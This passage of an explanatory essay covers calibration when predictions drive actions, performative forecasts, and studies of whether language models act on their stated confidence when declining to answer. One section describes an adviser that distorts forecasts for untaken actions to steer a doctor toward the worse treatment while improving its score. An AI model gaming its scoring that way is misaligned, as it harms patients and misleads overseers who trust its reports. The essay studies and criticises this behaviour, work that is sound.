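(new treatment − old treatment) × (event rate if treated − event rate if untreated),

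where treatment is 1 if doctors treat the group and 0 if they don't. The model stays calibrated only if this product is zero for both groups. Either doctors treat the group as before, or the treatment doesn't affect the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after use is useless for treatment decisions.

The proof requires each group to have its own predicted value. If several groups share one, changes in their outcomes can cancel out. For example, a treatment might raise survival by 20 points in half of the patients with a predicted survival of 50% and lower it by 20 points in the other half. If doctors start treating all of them, average survival stays at 50% and the model stays calibrated, but half of these patients are better off and half are worse off. With an unchanged mix of patients, calibration before and after use guarantees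 only that the average event rate at each predicted value stays the same.

"Useless" is also too strong, because an action can be worth taking even if it doesn't change the predicted event. People can use a rain forecast to keep dry, and the forecast can stay calibrated because umbrellas don't change the chance of rain. Similarly, if the cancer centre had instead stopped treating slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 80% and 50%, and the model would have been calibrated before and after. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't prolong their lives.

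Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast the umbrella with a rain dance, which is worthwhile only if it causes rain. If u is the payoff, a the action and Y the outcome, the effect of acting is

du/da = ∂u/∂a + (∂u/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a).

The first term is the action's direct benefit, which may depend on Y. An umbrella has only this kind of benefit, since it helps when it rains but doesn't affect whether it rains. A plain forecast of Y is enough to judge this term. The second term is the benefit from changing Y, which is the only benefit in the case of a rain dance. Judging it requires knowing what the action causes.

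Their medical example is hip and knee replacement, which does little for patients who die soon afterwards. Among older Americans who had the surgery, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. Among the tenth of patients the model rated most at risk, 24% did. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation might have caused them. A plain prediction is enough for the later deaths only if surgery doesn't affect them.

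### A probability for each action

When an action can change the event, the overseer needs two probabilities: q₀ if they don't act and q₁ if they do. With C and L as before, acting is better when C + q₁L < q₀L, or

q₀ − q₁ > C/L.

If acting always prevents the event, q₁ is zero and this becomes the ordinary cost-loss rule.

Suppose the side effects of radiotherapy are a tenth as bad as dying within six months. Treatment is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by more than 10 percentage points. It lowers the risk by 25 points for fast-growing tumours and by nothing for slow-growing ones. The centre's model correctly predicted a risk of 50% for patients with fast-growing tumours and 20% for those with slow-growing ones, but both were risks with treatment. Because the centre had treated everyone, its records contained no information about risks without treatment.

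A randomised trial can supply both probabilities. It would need about 170 patients with fast-growing tumours in each arm to measure the 25-point difference to within 10 points, with 95% confidence. Checking only the survival rate with treatment to the same precision takes about 96 such patients.

Past records can replace a trial if doctors treated some patients and not others, and if the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. If doctors tended to treat patients who looked stronger, and nobody recorded how strong patients looked, the treatment will seem more effective than it is. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. But doctors who treated such patients may have seen a good sign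 that the model missed.

Even with good estimates, the probabilities are hard to check because each patient is either treated or not. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates how long treated patients would have gone without the event if they hadn't been treated, then checks calibration against those estimated times. It adapts a method from a statin study that adjusted patients' risk from the time they started the drug. The check depends on a correct estimate of the treatment's effect. If that estimate is wrong, a model built on the same estimate could still pass.

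Knowing the probabilities of survival with and without treatment still isn't enough to tell how many people a change of treatment harms. Suppose 50% of patients survive with treatment and 25% without. Bounds in *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) imply that between 25% and 50% would survive only if treated. At the lower end, withholding treatment kills a quarter of patients and saves nobody. At the upper end, it kills half and saves a quarter who would have died with treatment.

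### An overseer who stops every flagged change

The software overseer has this problem when a change never runs. Reviewer C rated 400 of the 1,000 changes above the threshold, and 74 of those 400 were harmful. The overseer holds all 400, so none of the 74 causes harm. Someone who counts a held change as harmless will conclude that all 400 warnings were false alarms.

Reviewer C was perfectly calibrated, but its ECE on that record is 0.074. Its AUC falls from 0.89 to 0.30, which is worse than guessing, because the 3 harms on record all came from the changes it rated safest.

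Updating the reviewer on this record would be dangerous. It would then predict no risk for the 400 suspicious changes, and the overseer would pass all of the next 1,000 changes, raising the loss from 550 to 3,850. The harms would then appear, and the next update would restore the warnings. If each update used only the latest batch, losses would alternate between 550 and 3,850, averaging 2,200 per batch, compared with a loss of 1,000 from holding every change.

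The overseer should therefore record the outcome of a held change as unknown and find another way to learn it, such as passing a random 5% of flagged changes and counting each one 20 times in the calibration check. With C's ratings, the overseer would pass 15 changes rated at 0.08 and 5 rated at 0.5. Compared with holding them, this would add an average loss of 3 for each of the 15 and 24 for each of the 5, or 165 in total, which is more than a third of the 450 that C saves. Random checks add much less loss near the threshold, where passing a change is only slightly worse on average than holding it, and these cases also matter most for the decision.

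For some software, the overseer can run held changes on an isolated copy of the system. If the copy behaves like the real system, this reveals any harm without causing it. Judges who decide whether to jail people before trial can't run such a test. They can see whether a defendant they released commits a crime, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm's predictions could reduce crime, but stress that such gains depend on unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions.

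### Forecasts that alter what they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that content recommendations can be self-fulfilling, while traffic forecasts can be self-defeating because drivers avoid the predicted jam. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) models the probability of the outcome as depending on both the case and the prediction, and proposes intervention tests to detect the prediction's influence.

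In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in behaviour. The method may have to choose at random between forecasts.

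But these forecasts can be very uninformative. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast when the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 lower when it is above 0.5. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of about 0.25. Always forecasting 0 gives a much better score of 0.01, because the event then happens only 1% of the time. Always forecasting 1 gives the same score, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is a death, the two forecasts are equally accurate, but almost everyone dies under the second.

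Perdomo distinguishes stable predictors from optimal ones. A stable predictor does at least as well as any alternative on the data that results from its own use. An optimal predictor does best when each predictor is judged on the data that its own use would produce. The cancer centre's updated model is stable because its predictions match the survival rates that result from using it. Neither stability nor optimality measures how many patients die.

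### Advice about actions that nobody takes

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) propose forecasting the outcome under each action to address van Amsterdam and colleagues' concern that a correct forecast can be harmful.

In one of their examples, a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%. There will be few cases with distancing and many without it, so no single probability can be right. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. It could fail if, for example, a gloomy prognosis led patients to stop looking after themselves.

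The adviser can now distort the forecast for an action that nobody takes. Suppose treatment A succeeds half the time and treatment B a quarter of the time, and a doctor chooses the one with the higher forecast. If the adviser is honest, the doctor chooses A and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser instead gives A a 20% chance and B its correct 25%, the doctor chooses B and the expected score improves to about 0.19 (lower is better). Every forecast that anyone can check is perfectly calibrated, but the patient gets the worse treatment.

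Steering the doctor towards the treatment with the more predictable outcome improves the adviser's score because it lowers p(1 − p), the part of the expected Brier score that a forecast normally can't affect. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scores can't in general guarantee correct forecasts when forecasts influence actions.

One proposed remedy is to score the adviser by the user's own payoff, so the adviser scores highest when the user takes the best action. If the best action is known to beat the others by at least some margin, the score can also include a small bonus for accuracy without giving the adviser an incentive to steer the user's choice. Another remedy is to subtract an estimate of the uncertainty from the Brier score, which removes the reward for easy predictions. Neither remedy checks the forecasts for actions the user never takes.

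A third method, which they trace to work from 2011, does check them. The user sometimes chooses at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken, and divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If the doctor chose B only 5% of the time, each result with B would count 20 times. The method provides evidence about both treatments, but some patients have to receive the one that looks worse.

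## Language models that state their confidence but do not act on it

A risk score leaves the decision to a doctor, but a language model can make part of the decision by answering, answering with a stated confidence, or declining to answer. Ideally it would decline whenever the chance of error was too high for the person asking. Several studies from 2026 tested whether models do this when the prompt specifies how bad a wrong answer would be.

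### Confidence in words and in token probabilities

When a language model gives a probability, it is usually the probability that its own answer is correct. The simplest way to get this probability is to ask the model for it, and the result is called verbal confidence. Researchers may request a percentage or offer a list of phrases. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points.

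The other way is to read the probability from the model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability of each option's token. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true". Researchers call this method P(True).

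Token probabilities are often too extreme, but a simple correction can help. Kumaran and colleagues divided GPT-4o's log-probabilities by 4.1, which lowered its expected calibration error to 0.046. With only two options, this correction would turn 99% into about 75%. In the four models they studied, verbal and token-based confidence were only weakly correlated (about 0.3 to 0.4), and verbal confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But users can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models, so they have to rely on verbal confidence.

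Researchers score both kinds of confidence with ECE, the Brier score and AUC. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) show that a confidence measure can do well on these scores even if it doesn't depend on the answer. They simulated questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and a confidence measure based only on the question's difficulty. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUC of 0.83.

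Such a measure could still help an overseer decide which questions to take to an expert. But if the overseer asked twice about a drug and got two different doses, both would come with the same confidence. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 real models and found that most had this weakness to some degree.

### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models with a method they call RiskEval. They told each model that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points, and they asked for its confidence. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100.

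If the probability of being right is c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ on average. This is better than abstaining when

c > λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. This is the cost-loss rule again, with a wrong answer as the event and abstaining as the protection. C is the 1 point the model gives up by abstaining when it would have been right, and L is the 1 + λ point difference between a right answer and a wrong one. C/L is therefore 1/(1 + λ), so with a penalty of 10 the model should abstain if its chance of error is above about 9%.

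The questions came from three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is the hardest. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) created HLE because leading models were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*).

The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, which is correct, because a penalty doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be right. The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to explain why the models didn't abstain more. The first prompt asked for the model's best answer and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule, but a second prompt that told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

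Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if an outside rule had accepted its answers only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. The table shows the results on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Score, model decides | Score, outside rule decides | Gain |
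|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 | 0.313 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.685 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | −0.853 | −0.169 | 0.683 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | 0.786 | −0.842 | −0.185 | 0.657 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.741 | −0.795 | −0.115 | 0.680 |
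| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.875 | 0.846 | −0.862 | −0.295 | 0.567 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 0.761 | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.577 |
| Qwen3 Next Thinking | 0.935 | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 | 0.421 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. The gains in the last column seem to support this, since the outside rule used only the model's stated confidence and the penalty.

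### Ignored confidence or wrong confidence?

However, every model in the table would have gained even more by never answering, because all ten still scored below zero with the rule. The answers that passed the threshold were therefore right less often than the threshold requires. To score −0.462 under the rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash must have stated a confidence above the threshold on nearly half of the questions or more. Yet its average confidence of 85% and ECE of 0.73 imply that it was right on only about one question in eight.

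Two faults therefore lower the scores. The model doesn't apply the threshold to its stated confidence, and that confidence is too high in the range where a large penalty puts the threshold. The gain from the rule measures the loss due to the first fault, and the remaining shortfall below zero measures part of the loss due to the second. The rule recovers 99% of GPT-5-nano's loss relative to always abstaining, but only 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so overconfidence accounts for most of Gemini's loss.

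Two of the study's other measures can make overconfidence look like good judgement. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that agree with the rule, given the model's stated confidence, so a model that is sure of everything and answers everything is perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency on HLE, at 62%, but also the worst score under the rule. Regret has the same problem because Wang and colleagues calculate it from the stated confidence. Qwen3 Next Thinking had the lowest regret, although its own decisions scored −0.790.

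GPQA gives better evidence for their conclusion, because several models were fairly well calibrated on it. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.089, but only 16% of its decisions agreed with the rule. It scored −0.181 when it decided for itself and 0.007 with the rule. The rule also raised the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and the thinking version of DeepSeek V3.2 from below zero to just above it. These final scores are small partly because even a perfect model can't score more than 0.09 at a penalty of 10 or 0.01 at a penalty of 100. So on GPQA, these models' failure to act on their confidence probably explains most of their loss.

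The rule can also lower a model's score. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano was right about 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 81%, so the rule withheld many correct answers. The model's average score over all penalties fell from 0.434 to 0.425.

The HLE figures are also uncertain because Wang and colleagues used only 128 questions for each penalty. The prompts never gave the threshold, so a model had to work out that answering is worthwhile only above 91% confidence when the penalty is 10.

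### Evidence that models do use their confidence

Kumaran and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They first gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured their confidence without offering a way to abstain. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

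They also changed the confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B, whose internal workings are open to researchers. They measured the difference in the model's internal activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. This is causal evidence that some internal signal of confidence affects the decision to abstain.

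In the last part of the study, the prompt gave a threshold between 0% and 100% and told the model to abstain if its confidence was lower. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction closely. The fitted model puts the threshold at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at roughly

1.8 × confidence − 98,

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time when the instructed threshold was only 46%. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model following that instruction should have answered every question.

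The study shows that confidence can drive abstention, but it is less clear about how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Gemma rarely abstained at thresholds below 80% until they tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one that worked best.

Larger models respond somewhat to stated stakes. Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their prompts stated the reward for abstaining, which is another way to set the threshold. All four models abstained more as the reward rose. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5 scored 0.18 points per question when the prompt stated the reward and 0.05 when it didn't. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four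 models scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

### The wording moves abstention more than the stakes do

Moon separated the effects of the threshold and of mentioning abstention. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it.

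Some models also made many inconsistent decisions. One version declined up to 40% of the questions at some threshold but answered them at a higher one. That makes no sense if its confidence stayed the same, though the stated threshold might have changed it.

The models might have failed only because they had no good estimate of their chance of being right, so Moon gave them one. Moon showed each model its own answer, told it that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, and asked it whether to give the answer or abstain under the stated rule. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but raising the threshold still changed their abstention on ordinary questions by less than 4 points.

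Earlier turns in a conversation can have a large effect too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that had to judge a claim from evidence. When the evidence was neutral, Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often if an earlier assistant message had stated the claim confidently. An insistent user had the opposite effect on gpt-oss, raising abstention by 41.3 points. (The user had asked the model to confirm the claim, so some of these abstentions may simply mean that the model couldn't confirm it.)

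Xia and colleagues found that most of their methods gave similar confidence scores when they reworded the prompt and the answer kept its meaning. This suggests that a model's confidence may stay steady under changes of wording that would alter its decision to abstain, though they didn't test conversations with a pushy user or an earlier mistake.

### Training models to abstain or to report

Developers could try to train models to follow a stated threshold. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, using targets based on the model's own recalibrated P(True), and then tested it on other thresholds. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. Asking it to reply in a few words raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%.

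A version trained on four thresholds answered 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75, so it did at least answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. When asked for a short reply, it still answered 93%. In earlier work that Moon reviews, models each trained for a single penalty did better than an outside threshold when the penalty was high, but one model trained for many penalties responded only weakly to them.

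Developers can also train the stated confidence. Suppose the training reward is

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The second part is the squared error from the Brier score, so honest confidence earns the highest average reward. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average reward for honesty is p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

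This reward covers all thresholds at once, but it has the Brier score's weakness at the extremes. Stating 99% when the true chance is 95% reduces the average reward by only 0.0016. Someone who faces a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer and accepts that answer loses about 4 points on average.

Moon trained models to state confidence close to their recalibrated P(True), with mixed results. In two of three runs on OLMo 3, the model learned to output 29% for almost every answer. The training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where applying an external threshold of 0.75 to the trained confidence scored higher than always abstaining. These were small training runs, so they don't show what a large developer could achieve.

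A model can make fewer mistakes simply by answering fewer questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares training methods that answer the same share of questions. It then separates gains from giving better answers from gains from withholding wrong answers more effectively, and only the latter are gains in judging when to abstain.

Training can also fail to carry over to new questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a separate calibrated filter that decides whether to show an answer. It tests thresholds not used in training and questions from a different dataset, and concludes that better selection of answers does not show that a model will abstain reliably across datasets.

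### What readers infer from a model's prose

Most people never see a model's confidence stated as a probability, so for now they have to judge how sure it is from the way it writes. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that users don't normally ask a model to state its confidence, and studies hedging in ordinary sentences as an alternative.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge whether a language model's answer is right. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence read from the models' token probabilities. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better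 than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". As expected, readers trusted answers more when the explanation began with a more confident phrase. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them recognise wrong answers. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

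*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar effect on a different task. Explanations raised 28 people's confidence in their predictions of a model's answers from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. Readers' estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites another study in which displaying confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions.

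This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the people in Steyvers and colleagues' study could respond to a warning only by choosing another answer. They knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected the model's answer they were right only 33% of the time. An overseer who can call an expert, run a test or do nothing can make better use of the same warning.

### Who applies the threshold?

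A model that sometimes abstains has already applied its own threshold, even if the overseer can't see it. Kalai and colleagues give figures for two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The last three columns show how much each model's results would be worth to people with different penalties for a wrong answer.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
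|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 21.8 | −54.9 | −208.3 |
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

With an ordinary prompt, o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini is the better choice for anyone with a penalty above about 0.08. Forcing GPT-5-mini to answer added 61.7 answers per 100 questions, and only about 9% of these were right, so most of the answers it had withheld were wrong. GPT-5-mini is still worse than no adviser for someone with a penalty of 1 or 3. Some of its answers may be reliable enough for that person, but they can't tell which ones without a probability.

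An adviser's hidden threshold can also change when its developer releases a new version. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer, for example because information was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 80% for GPT-5.

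Lei and colleagues gave each question its own cost for a wrong answer and set the cost of an unnecessary refusal at 2 points. A refusal is no longer free, so the threshold for answering becomes

(L − 2)/(1 + L),

where L is the cost of a wrong answer. For L = 10 it is 0.73 instead of 0.91. On their overall measure of usefulness, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.730 and GPT-5 scored 0.735. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.823, although it answered only 62% of the answerable questions correctly. It lost less when mistakes were costly, while GPT-5.6 Sol did better in subjects where they were cheap.

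Letting models reason for longer before replying had a similar effect. In all four models that Lei and colleagues tested this way, it raised accuracy on answerable questions but also led the models to answer more of the questions they should have declined. For MiMo V2.5, overall usefulness fell from 0.748 to 0.691.

These rankings depend on the costs, which language models estimated by comparing questions. Recognizing that a question has no answer is also a different skill from judging whether one's own answer is right. But the results show that a more accurate model can be a worse adviser for someone who relies on it to decline questions.

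If the adviser reports a probability, each overseer can apply their own threshold. Farmers with different circumstances needed probabilities about the monsoon for the same reason. Suppose a calibrated model answers only when its confidence is above 77%. Someone with a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer would lose about 19 points on average by accepting an answer that was 80% likely to be right. Someone with a penalty of 1 would miss an average gain of 0.4 points whenever the model withheld an answer that was 70% likely to be right. Both could make the right choice if they saw the answer and its probability.

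There is still a case for withholding some answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could have no calibration error by giving only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence. Some users would ignore the warning, so it may be better not to show them such answers. Software outside the model can withhold answers below a confidence threshold that the overseer sets, so that the stakes are counted only once and the threshold stays visible.

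That software needs accurate probabilities near the overseer's threshold, and the stated confidence on HLE was far from accurate there. Recalibrating on past answers can help. When Moon did this for OLMo 3's P(True) and accepted answers above 0.75, the results beat always abstaining with 200 checked answers but not with 100.

The past answers also have to come from questions similar to the new ones. Moon recalibrated the small models on one set of trivia questions and applied the same threshold to a set about less familiar subjects. The software then accepted 29% of the answers and scored worse than it would have by accepting none.
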